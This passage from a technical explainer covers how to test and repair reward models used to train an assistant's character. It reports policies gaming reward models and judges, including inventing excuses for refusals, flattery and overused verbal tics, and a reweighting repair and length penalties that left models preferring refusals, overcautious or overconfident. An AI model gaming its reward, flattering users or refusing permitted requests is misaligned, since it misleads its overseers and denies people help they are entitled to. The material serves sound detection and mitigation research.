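The number of prompts matters because the trait's effect is small. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1 point, its average over 20 prompts has a standard error of 0.22, so a result of 0.35 could be chance. Over 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.07.

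Writing the versions is the hard part. Formatting can simply be deleted. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 formatted answers and strip out only the formatting symbols, used a program to confirm that none remained, and read 50 pairs to check that the content was unchanged. Changing how much curiosity a text shows requires rewriting it, and a language model tends to change other things when it rewrites. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typing errors, whichever feature it is supposed to change.

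Such corrections can reverse a result. For example, a response might score 2.0, with exclamation marks adding 0.3 points and typing errors subtracting 0.5. A rewrite without the exclamation marks also corrects the errors and scores 2.2, so the exclamation marks seem to lower the score. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the response a second time, putting the exclamation marks back but leaving the errors corrected. This second rewrite scores 2.5, and comparing it with the first gives the true effect of 0.3. For the same reason, all four versions in the test should be rewrites.

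The method gives the right average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of everything else. The first assumption is doubtful for character. A model will probably lengthen an answer when it adds curiosity and shorten it when it removes curiosity, so the change in length does not cancel. The developer can at least measure length and other obvious markers in all four versions and have people read a sample.

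Reber and colleagues also point out that adding a feature to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it. The effect of adding it matters more here, because a policy in training adds the marker to answers that would not otherwise have had it.

OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without creature words was weaker than this test because it used different answers to the same task. Even a perfect four-version test measures only what the reward model rewards. To find out whether people want the same thing, the developer has to show them the same texts and calculate a figure such as miscalibration.

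### Benchmarks that control for style

Public benchmarks use a similar design to test general quality. Liu, Yao and colleagues' *RM-Bench* (2024), the source of the earlier figures on formatting, has 1,327 prompts. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so a reward model can't pick the right one by recognizing the writer. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The styles match in three of them, the right answer has the more elaborate style in three, and the wrong answer does in the other three.

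Accuracy on the last three comparisons, or "hard accuracy", measures how well a reward model resists being swayed by style. A leading reward model of 2024 scored 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. But a low score could come from a bias toward length, formatting or both, because on the chat prompts, short right answers average 40 tokens and formatted wrong answers average 489. To find out which bias is responsible, a developer can look at the nine comparisons separately.

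*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has a section called Ties that suggests a useful test for character, although the benchmark does not vary style. The questions in Ties, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have several equally good answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

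A developer could build the same test from several equally curious answers in different styles and a few dull ones. The reward model in the invented example would fail this test because it scores the two curious versions 1.8 points apart and puts the lower one 1.4 points below the higher-scoring dull version.

Neither benchmark measures a character trait. RM-Bench covers factual errors, code, mathematics and safety. A good benchmark score also doesn't reliably predict what happens in training. Across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of answers chosen by best-of-n sampling. But when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, all the reasonably good ones produced similar policies, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different model family than the policy. They also found a weak link between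 scores on other benchmarks and reinforcement learning results, although Liu, Yao and colleagues report a strong link for their own benchmark.

### Markers nobody suspected

The four-version test only works if the developer already suspects a marker. Automatic methods can supply suspects by searching the preference data. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, do this in four steps:

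1. An embedding model converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers subtract one response's numbers from the other's.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit encourages each feature to have one recognisable meaning.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ. Another model labels further pairs using only the description, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature.
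4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant.

In hh-rlhf, responses that expressed uncertainty won 14 percentage points less often, and responses that gave direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question won 7 points more often. A reward model trained on these data might give a curious assistant lower scores for asking questions. Chatbot Arena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, but in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, informality counted against a response more than any other feature compared. A developer who adds public preference data to a character dataset could therefore strengthen or weaken playfulness without intending to.

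These are correlations, and they describe the data rather than any particular reward model. The features account for only about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing, so they leave some of what it learns unexplained.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) checks whether a trained model uses a suspected pattern. A language model writes each pattern as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that predict the label in two separate parts of the data, then edits each one out of some examples to see whether the trained model's prediction changes. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT, an older language model, relied on nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa on only six.

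They also searched RewardBench 2 but did not test a reward model on the results. In the safety questions, the strongest pattern was an apologetic refusal, which predicted the label every time it occurred. This pattern may reflect the right answer rather than a fault in the data, because Malik and colleagues built each safety question from one response that declines the request and three that comply. Statistical patterns alone don't show whether a feature is the trait itself or only accompanies it, so a person has to decide.

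The two methods miss different things. A program can detect "goblin" or "rather than" exactly, but no simple rule identifies a flattering tone. The autoencoder can detect tone, but with only 32 features it would probably miss a single rare word.

The developer should test any suspicion on the reward model, because plausible explanations are often wrong. He, Wu and colleagues (2026, *RewardExplainer*) had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses and suggest which behaviours a reward model had favoured. They then added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For three reward models, only 35% to 38% of the suggestions passed both tests, with the score rising when the behaviour was added and falling when it was removed. If the edits had moved scores up or down at random, 25% would have passed. A model that they trained on the outcomes of such tests did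 better, at 38% to 48%, but most of its suggestions still failed. Poor rewrites may have caused some of the failures.

### Watching the policy during training

Once training starts, the developer can repeat the measurement that Gao and colleagues made with their gold model. The developer saves the policy's weights at intervals and has each saved version, or checkpoint, answer the same prompts. The developer then plots the reward model's score and a separate measure of the trait against KL divergence. If the score keeps rising while the trait measure levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model, and the developer can return to the checkpoint where the trait measure peaked.

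Human judgements are the best source for the second line, but detecting a small change takes many of them. If people prefer one checkpoint to the starting model in 60% of comparisons and a later checkpoint in 55%, the developer needs about 780 comparisons for each checkpoint before the drop reaches two standard errors. A judge model and a second reward model trained on separate preference pairs are both far cheaper, though the second reward model will share any bias common to both sets of pairs.

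A developer can count every word and short phrase in the policy's answers and compare the rates with the starting model's. This requires no judge, and nobody has to suggest a word such as "goblin" first. Suppose a word occurs in 10 of the starting model's 10,000 answers and in 40 of the policy's. If the true rate had not changed, an increase this large would happen by chance only about once in 84,000 times, so a search of 50,000 words and phrases would produce fewer than one such false alarm on average. With only 1,000 answers from each model, the same rates would give counts of 1 and 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

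Counting the answers that contain a word is better than counting every use, because a single fantasy story may mention goblins fifty times. The result also depends on which model the developer compares against. GPT-5.5's supervised training examples already contained the creature words, so a comparison with the model from the end of supervised training could have missed the habit. Comparing with an older model or with human writing would avoid this. Word counts will not reveal flattery if the policy phrases it differently each time.

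Entropy, the average of −log(probability) over the policy's own word choices, is another signal that takes little compute to measure. In Moehlert's experiment, it fell from 3.55 to 2.03. If these figures use natural logarithms and refer to single tokens, the policy went from the equivalent of about 35 equally likely choices to about 8.

Entropy can also fall because a policy has learned something useful. Moehlert saw similar instability in later runs in which the mannerisms had disappeared. One overused word barely affects entropy, so a policy could mention goblins constantly while its entropy looked normal. A sharp fall is a good reason to read the answers, but it doesn't identify the problem.

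Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, look at the policy's activations instead of its text. As Lambert explains, the method starts from a description of a trait and generates two groups of responses, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. To monitor the policy, the developer measures how far its activations lie in that direction:

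reading = (activations · vector) / length of the vector

According to Maiya et al., Chen et al. showed that these vectors can track a trait during fine-tuning. A developer rewarding warmth could therefore monitor a vector for sycophancy and investigate any rise in its reading.

A persona vector will also pick up any marker that accompanies the trait in the examples. Suppose activations have only two numbers, the first for curiosity and the second for exclamation marks. The curious examples average (3, 2) and the others (1, 0), so the vector is (2, 2). A policy that goes from (1, 0) to (1, 3) is no more curious, but its projection onto the vector rises from 0.7 to 2.8, close to the curious examples' 3.5. Examples from the four-version test should reduce this problem, because the developer can subtract versions that differ in curiosity but have the same number of exclamation marks.

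### Testing the finished assistant

Maiya and colleagues test a finished model's character by having it choose between traits. The system prompt names two traits, picked at random from a list of about 150 such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model answers a real user's message, and a judge model decides which trait the answer shows. The researchers compute Elo scores from 25,000 of these judgements. A trait that scores 100 points higher than another should be chosen over it 64% of the time.

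This test can reveal changes in traits that nobody meant to train, which matters because training one trait can change others. But it needs a lot of data. With 25,000 judgements, each trait takes part in about 330 choices, and its win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Moehlert used far fewer judgements to save money, which raised the standard error to about 9 points. The test measures which role a model picks when told to pick one, and the model may behave differently without that instruction.

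In a second test, Maiya and colleagues checked whether the character survives an attempt to remove it. They trained ModernBERT, a small language model, as a classifier to recognise which of their 11 personas had written a response. They then added instructions to break character, in eight wordings, to 500 prompts and checked whether the classifier could still identify the persona. In a related test, the original model answered first, and the character-trained model took over when the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.86 and 0.95 for the three fully trained models and between 0.66 and 0.84 for versions that had completed only the DPO stage.

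A high score shows that the persona has some persistent feature, but that feature could be a marker rather than the trait. If a policy began most of its answers with "A bold", as Moehlert's often did, the classifier could easily recognise it under any instruction. To check, the developer could delete the most distinctive phrases and punctuation from the answers and see how far the classifier's score drops.

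Asking the assistant about its own personality takes less work but is much less reliable. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models standard personality questionnaires and then measured their behaviour. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking and a sycophancy test that checked whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagreed. Only about 24% of the links between reported traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that research on people predicts, which is about what chance would produce. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had no clear effect on their sycophancy.

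The largest models did better. The links went in the expected direction 82% of the time for a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, the only model clearly better than chance. A model's traits might also relate to its behaviour consistently but differently from the human pattern, which Han and colleagues would count as a mismatch. They studied personas set by prompts, not character training, and character training could make self-reports even less informative. The last stage of Maiya and colleagues' method includes 10,000 texts in which the model describes its own character, so a questionnaire given afterwards might mainly test how well the model had learned those descriptions.

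An automated audit compares the assistant's behaviour with the constitution that describes its character. One model turns each statement into scenarios and plays the user for several turns, and a judge model decides whether the assistant followed the statement. This can expose an assistant that gives an honest answer at first but abandons it after the third objection. If 300 scenarios produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate for scenarios of that kind is below about 1%.

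The scenarios should include everyday requests as well as hostile ones. Moehlert mentions Anthropic research in which innocuous-sounding messages reliably made carefully trained personas act out of character. An audit will still miss a habit that the constitution doesn't cover, such as talking about goblins. Flattery will also pass the audit if the constitution requires the assistant to validate users' views.

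People who read many answers together can notice problems that no test was designed to find. Examples include the refusals that Liu, Yu and colleagues' gold judge had rewarded and the oddness that some of OpenAI's testers sensed in GPT-4o.

Readers need to see many answers to notice repetition. If a phrase appears in 2% of answers, someone who reads 50 has a 26% chance of seeing it at least twice, and someone who reads 200 has a 91% chance. The developer can mix in answers from the starting model, hide which model wrote each batch, and ask readers to describe any differences they notice. Asking which answer they prefer would reintroduce the limits of pairwise comparison.

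### When the judge makes the same mistakes

Many of these checks depend on a judge model or a classifier, which may respond to the same markers as the reward model. Shinoda and colleagues acknowledge that the judges in their own evaluation may share the biases of the models they assess. The problem is worse in Maiya and colleagues' preference test because GLM 4.5 Air is both writer and judge.

A bias shared by the reward model and the judge can hide over-optimisation. In the earlier worked example, the reward model's score was T + 0.5M. If a judge has a weaker form of the same bias, so that its rating is T + 0.3M, its average rating is 1.15 times the optimisation strength. That average rises from 4.6 at strength 4, where the real value peaks, to 9.2 at strength 8, where the real value has lost its entire gain. A developer who plotted the judge's ratings beside the score would see both rise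 and keep training.

A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether it shares the reward model's errors. Suppose the judge and the reward model are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4%, and the judge will catch most of the reward model's errors. If both are wrong on 15%, the judge will miss three-quarters of them. The developer can estimate the overlap from a few hundred pairs that people have labelled, preferably pairs in which the trait and the marker conflict. Running the judge through the four-version test would show which markers it favours.

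Choosing a judge from another company may not help much, since Zhang and colleagues tested two judge models from different developers and both favoured the same markers. Some precautions deal with only one bias. Fein and colleagues found that the order of answers affects reward models, and judges can have the same weakness. When Maiya and colleagues had a judge compare the coherence of two responses, they kept only the verdicts that stayed the same after swapping the order. This removes the effect of order but not a preference for longer answers. Word counts avoid these biases, since a program's count of exclamation marks doesn't depend on how appealing they are.

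### What to run first, and what it costs

It makes sense to start with the checks that can prevent a bad training run and save the resource-intensive ones until there is something specific to confirm. The quantities below are rough estimates based on the examples above.

| Stage | Check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before training the reward model | Search the preference pairs for unsuspected features, and read a sample | One small autoencoder, some model calls and a few hours of reading |
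| Before training the policy | Four-version test of each suspected marker | About 800 rewritten texts per marker, with a sample checked by people |
| Before training the policy | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 | Roughly 8,000 scores for each, with no new texts to write |
| At every checkpoint | Word and phrase counts, entropy | 10,000 answers for the counts; almost nothing for entropy |
| At every checkpoint | Persona vectors for the trait and its likely side effects | Example responses for each trait, and access to the activations |
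| At some checkpoints | Judge model's ratings plotted against KL | Thousands of model calls, and a few hundred human labels to check the judge |
| Around the apparent peak | Human comparisons | About 800 judgements per checkpoint |
| Before release | Trait choices, persona classifier and audit | 25,000 answers and as many judgements for the trait choices; hundreds of conversations for the audit |
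| Before release, and whenever another check raises an alarm | Close reading | Around 200 answers per reader, or a few hours |

The four-version test is the most useful check on a character reward for the effort it takes, because it can find a serious fault before the developer trains a policy. The developer should repeat it during training with texts based on the policy's latest answers, since a reward model can be accurate on ordinary text but wrong on what the policy has learned to write. Passing the test does not guarantee that the reward model is accurate, and there is a proof that an audit on fixed texts cannot certify a repaired reward model.

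If money is short, a developer can most easily postpone the large trait-choice test. A smaller version like Moehlert's is too noisy to detect modest changes, and the same budget would pay for many more answers to count and read.

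## Does correcting one bias remove the problem?

Correcting one bias often doesn't remove the problem. Several methods make a reward model depend less on length, formatting or jargon, but the correction can strengthen another bias or remove something useful. A corrected reward model can pass its tests and still train a worse assistant. This evidence comes from reward models for general quality, because nobody appears to have published a comparable study of a corrected reward model for character.

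All the methods below try to change what earns a high score, which a KL penalty doesn't do.

### Penalising length

The simplest repair subtracts points for length:

corrected score = score − λ × length

The developer has to choose λ (lambda), the penalty for each extra word or token. If λ is too low, the policy still pads its answers, and if it is too high, the policy leaves out things the user needed.

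ODIN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead separates out length inside the reward model. The reward model has two outputs, or "heads". Training pushes one to follow length and the other to ignore it, and the developer then discards the length head. Chen and colleagues reported that this almost eliminated the correlation between score and length and improved the trained policy. Both methods require the developer to name the marker in advance, and length is unusually easy to name and measure.

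### Adding pairs in which the marker loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on extra preference pairs. To make these, they found pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. This trained the models to score the chosen response above one with the added feature. They also mixed in ordinary pairs so that the training data didn't become too unusual.

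On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. Their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed. The results for individual features varied a great deal:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The method worked best on features that the reward models had favored far more than people did. The models already chose flattering text slightly less often than people did, and lists about equally often, so pushing against these features overcorrected.

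Added pairs of this kind teach the reward model to penalise a feature, whereas tie training is meant to stop the feature from affecting the score. Developers who use added pairs should first compare the reward model's preferences with people's, and correct only the features that the model overrates.

### Giving some pairs more weight

Wang and colleagues kept the existing pairs and changed each one's weight in training. To choose the weights, they took a trained reward model and sampled many slightly altered versions that still fitted its training data reasonably well. If the versions that did better on a pair also did better on a set of test questions, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on those questions.

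The weights were chosen to make the reward model more accurate on RM-Bench comparisons where style favours the wrong answer, and less accurate where style favours the right one. After a reward model with 9 billion parameters was retrained, its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the first group and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the second. Where the styles matched, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

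The repair had a serious side effect on the RM-Bench safety questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. When the right answer also had the more elaborate style, accuracy fell from 96.3% before the repair to 52.2% after it, so the reward model now often preferred a refusal.

Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal less than half its length. The method had given these pairs little weight, presumably because they seemed to train a preference for length. It gave 27% of them a negative weight, which it handles by swapping the labels, so those pairs trained the reward model to prefer the refusal. When the researchers restored all the pairs to their normal weight, accuracy fell by 13 points instead of 44, and the correction for style worked as well as before.

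A finer target that treated each subject separately nearly eliminated the safety problem, but it corrected style less and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points, compared with 1.4 for the simpler target.

Calculating the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The weights also worked on smaller and larger models in the same family, but had little effect on a Llama model. The main results come from the benchmark that defined the target, so they probably overstate how well the repair would work on other text.

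### Editing the reward model's activations

Sun and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Their method, SteerRM, uses a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into many separate features. They used their 500 pairs of formatted and plain answers to pick the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting. SteerRM sets those features to zero whenever the reward model scores a response.

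Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points when the wrong answer had the better style, fell by 5.1 points when the right answer had it, and fell by about 1 point when the styles matched. The accuracy gap between the first two cases shrank from about 42 points to 30, so the models kept much of their style bias. Some of the remaining bias may be a preference for length, which RM-Bench also varies and which these features don't target.

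The choice of features matters. In a cruder version, the researchers subtracted the whole average difference between formatted and plain text. Overall accuracy dropped to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing, evidently because that difference also contained information about content.

Features from one reward model can also harm another. Ten features found in a Skywork model greatly reduced the formatting bias of a Tülu model but lowered its accuracy from 73.8% to 63.4% on answers with matching styles.

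### Combining several models or judges

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and takes the average or the lowest score. This helps with errors that differ between models. Suppose five reward models each make random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and all five give a bonus of 0.2 points for exclamation marks. Averaging reduces the standard deviation of the random error to about 0.22 points but leaves the bonus at 0.2.

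Taking the lowest score works if at least one model doesn't share the bias. The four models that Zhang and colleagues tested disagreed about emojis but all strongly favoured bold text, so an ensemble of them could avoid rewarding emojis but would still reward bold. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that their ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the members shared some errors.

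The same limit applies to the people or models who label the pairs. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can in principle recover the factors that ought to matter from several labellers' judgements, even if nobody has named the biases. The proof requires, among other conditions, that every labeller respond to all of those factors and that no bias be shared by all the labellers. If every labeller likes exclamation marks, no one can tell from the data whether they are a real part of warmth. A pipeline in which one model labels every pair, as in Anthropic's 2024 account, can't meet the condition about shared biases unless that model has none.

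Ng and colleagues have another result that applies when the developer can measure the bias, as with length. It recovers only factors that are independent of length, so if curious answers tend to be longer, this approach could remove some of the curiosity along with the padding.

### Replacing the reward model with a judge or a rubric

A developer can also have a judge model score the policy's answers using a written description of the trait or a rubric (a list of points to check). The main advantage is that people can read the instructions and delete a faulty one, such as the instruction for Bhattacharjee and colleagues' judge to reward validating the user's views.

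Policies exploit judges too. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, one policy got high scores by inventing excuses for refusing. Judges also have biases that nobody wrote into their instructions, such as the strong preference for flattering text that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

A rubric can turn a trait into a list of markers. A rubric for curiosity might give a point for asking a follow-up question, and a policy could earn that point by ending every answer with a question, even when the user is in a hurry. The developer would at least know to look for the cause in the rubric.

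Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues study this kind of exploitation in *Reward hacking in rubric-based reinforcement learning* (2026). Lamparth and colleagues conclude from that work that an evaluator using the same specification as the reward tends to repeat the reward's mistakes. A developer who trains against a rubric therefore needs a different way to evaluate the result.

### How removing one marker can strengthen another

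Lamparth and colleagues call the general problem "reward bias substitution". Markers tend to occur together, so a reward for one also affects the others. When a developer removes that reward, the policy may earn reward through a different marker.

For example, suppose the starting model's responses vary in real quality, length and confidence, and each of these follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Longer answers contain more hedges, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Longer answers are also slightly better, so length and quality have a correlation of 0.2. Confidence and quality are unrelated.

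score = quality + 0.5 × length + 0.5 × confidence

At the KL-penalised optimum, the average of each feature is the sum of the score's weights, each multiplied by its feature's correlation with the feature in question, divided by β. With β at 0.5, the averages are:

| Weight on length | Average length | Average confidence | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (original) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0 (bias removed) | −0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
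| −0.5 (length penalised) | −1.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the policy's confidence, even though the reward for confidence stays the same. The original reward had pushed the policy towards long answers, which contain more hedging, so the length bias had been limiting the confidence bias. Quality falls because the reward for length had also selected for slightly better answers.

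The result depends on the starting model. If its longer answers tended to be more confident, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and confidence, the same repair would reduce average confidence from 1.5 to 1.0.

### What happened when researchers penalised length

Lamparth and colleagues tested this in training. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.2 3B against a recent 8-billion-parameter reward model, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. They did four training runs for each value of λ, then gave the models several tests. In one, the models answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right.

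| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But at the highest penalty, the models got 59% of the trivia questions wrong while giving their answers, on average, an 84% chance of being right. Their stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were correct. The penalty caused these problems, since they did not appear when the models were trained without it. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

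The researchers argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes words, and that reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, and about four-fifths of that came from lower accuracy. The penalty might have made the models' factual answers worse in some other way, while confidence rose slightly. The researchers could have tested their explanation by measuring whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident of two equally long answers from the policy, but they didn't.

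The size of the effect is also uncertain. At the highest penalty, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 0.29 to 0.52, and the experiment used only one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw a different side effect in three other models, which became overcautious and refused too much when trained with a length penalty. They give examples of this but don't measure the difference from training without the penalty.

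### Shorter answers can be more flattering

A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit. Other Reddit users had judged them all to be in the wrong. Responses endorsing the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. Explaining to someone why they were wrong presumably takes more words than agreeing.

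If the same link holds in other conversations, a penalty meant to make a warm assistant less long-winded would slightly favour flattery. The training experiment showed no sign of this. The models abandoned correct answers under pressure from users in 58% of cases without a penalty and 60% with the highest one, a difference that could easily be chance. But that test measures whether a model abandons a correct answer, which may have little to do with whether it approves of someone's behaviour.

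### Why tests on fixed texts can't settle the question

Most tests of a reward model use a fixed set of texts. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from such a set can always distinguish a real repair from a change that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the policy worse, even if the developer knows the real quality of every text in the set. The theorem covers RM-Bench, the four-version test and the main accuracy figure of RewardBench 2, and it applies to rubric scores as well as ordinary reward models.

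The proof uses a single reward model whose score is the sum of length, another marker and real quality. The repair removes length. In the test texts, the three features are unrelated. The developer then trains four policies from four different starting models, in which length goes with different things. With β at 1, the repair has these effects:

| Correlation of length with the other marker | Correlation of length with quality | Change in the other marker | Change in quality | Outcome |
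|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in their starting models. The reward model, the repair and the test texts are the same, so each test on those texts gives the same result in all four cases and provides no information about the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in the other marker as a side effect, even the falls in this table, which a developer might welcome. Reversing the sign of that correlation turns each fall into a rise, and the proof still holds.

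A matching theorem gives a test that always identifies the correct outcome. The developer trains one policy against the original reward and another against the repaired one, then measures how the two policies' answers differ in real quality and in every other unwanted marker. The test works because the outcomes are defined by exactly these differences. In practice, the hard part is measuring real quality, which again requires people or an independent judge.

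The negative theorem assumes that the test texts differ from the starting model's own answers. If the texts instead come from the starting model and the developer knows β, the developer can reweight them by e^(score/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

Fixed tests are still informative, even though they can't prove that a repair worked. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and compared their benchmark accuracy with the quality of the resulting policies. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

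### Do published repairs hold up?

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported all the evidence that the second theorem requires. In five, real quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the decline appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues repeated the tests. Twelve others showed that the policy improved but didn't report what happened to other markers. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's quality. These repairs may have worked, but readers can't tell whether they had side effects.

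One of the repeated tests shows that a correction can look more effective than it is. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve that predicts a response's score from its length, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. Across five reward models, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

That correlation mixes answers to different prompts, while a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. Suppose a simple question has answers of 100 and 200 words, which score 3 and 0, and a harder question has answers of 400 and 500 words, which score 4 and 1. Over all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero, but for each question, the shorter answer scores 3 points higher.

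Something similar happened with the real reward models. After the repair, all four newer ones scored shorter answers to the same prompt higher, and three had a stronger length bias than before. When Lamparth and colleagues used the repaired models to pick the best of several answers, quality improved in some cases and declined in others. One model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

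Fein and colleagues got better results by removing the direction in the reward model's activations that separates long answers from short ones. After allowing for length, the answers chosen after this repair beat those chosen before it in 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons with four of the five reward models, but in only 46.2% with the fifth. Correcting a single bias can therefore improve the result, though the gains were mostly small and the researchers didn't measure the effect on other markers.

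### Testing a repair to a reward for character

Suppose a developer has trained a reward model for warmth, found that it favours exclamation marks and corrected it. Following the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues, the developer would then do the following:

1. **List the other markers to watch.** Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For warmth, the developer might add emojis, pet names and praise for the user's question.
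2. **Compare what the two rewards select.** The cheapest way is to sample 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and let the original and repaired reward models each pick their favourites.
3. **Measure warmth separately,** using people or a judge with different instructions from the reward.
4. **Repeat the test with a starting model from another family,** because the same repair can have different effects.
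5. **Compare the spread of the scores before and after,** because a change in their scale acts like a change in β.

In a hypothetical example, correcting a reward model's bias toward exclamation marks lowers the share of chosen answers that contain them from 40% to 15%, but the share that begin by praising the question rises from 10% to 18%. With 500 answers in each group, the standard error of that 8-point rise is about 2 points, so it is unlikely to be chance. The correction has reduced one bias but increased another. Finding no new bias would be less conclusive, because choosing the best of 16 answers shifts the distribution by a KL divergence of only about 1.8, and reinforcement learning often shifts it much further.

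If the full correction makes the assistant less warm, the developer can try removing only part of the reward for the marker. If some partial correction makes the assistant warmer, the full correction went too far. If every partial correction also makes it less warm, the marker was probably part of the trait, as jokes are part of being humorous.

This procedure covers only the markers on the list. Counting words would extend it to verbal habits, but not to a new tone. Comparing averages can also miss changes that cancel out. If the repaired reward makes the assistant more flattering to upset users and less flattering to everyone else, the average may not change, so the developer should also compare results for different kinds of conversation.
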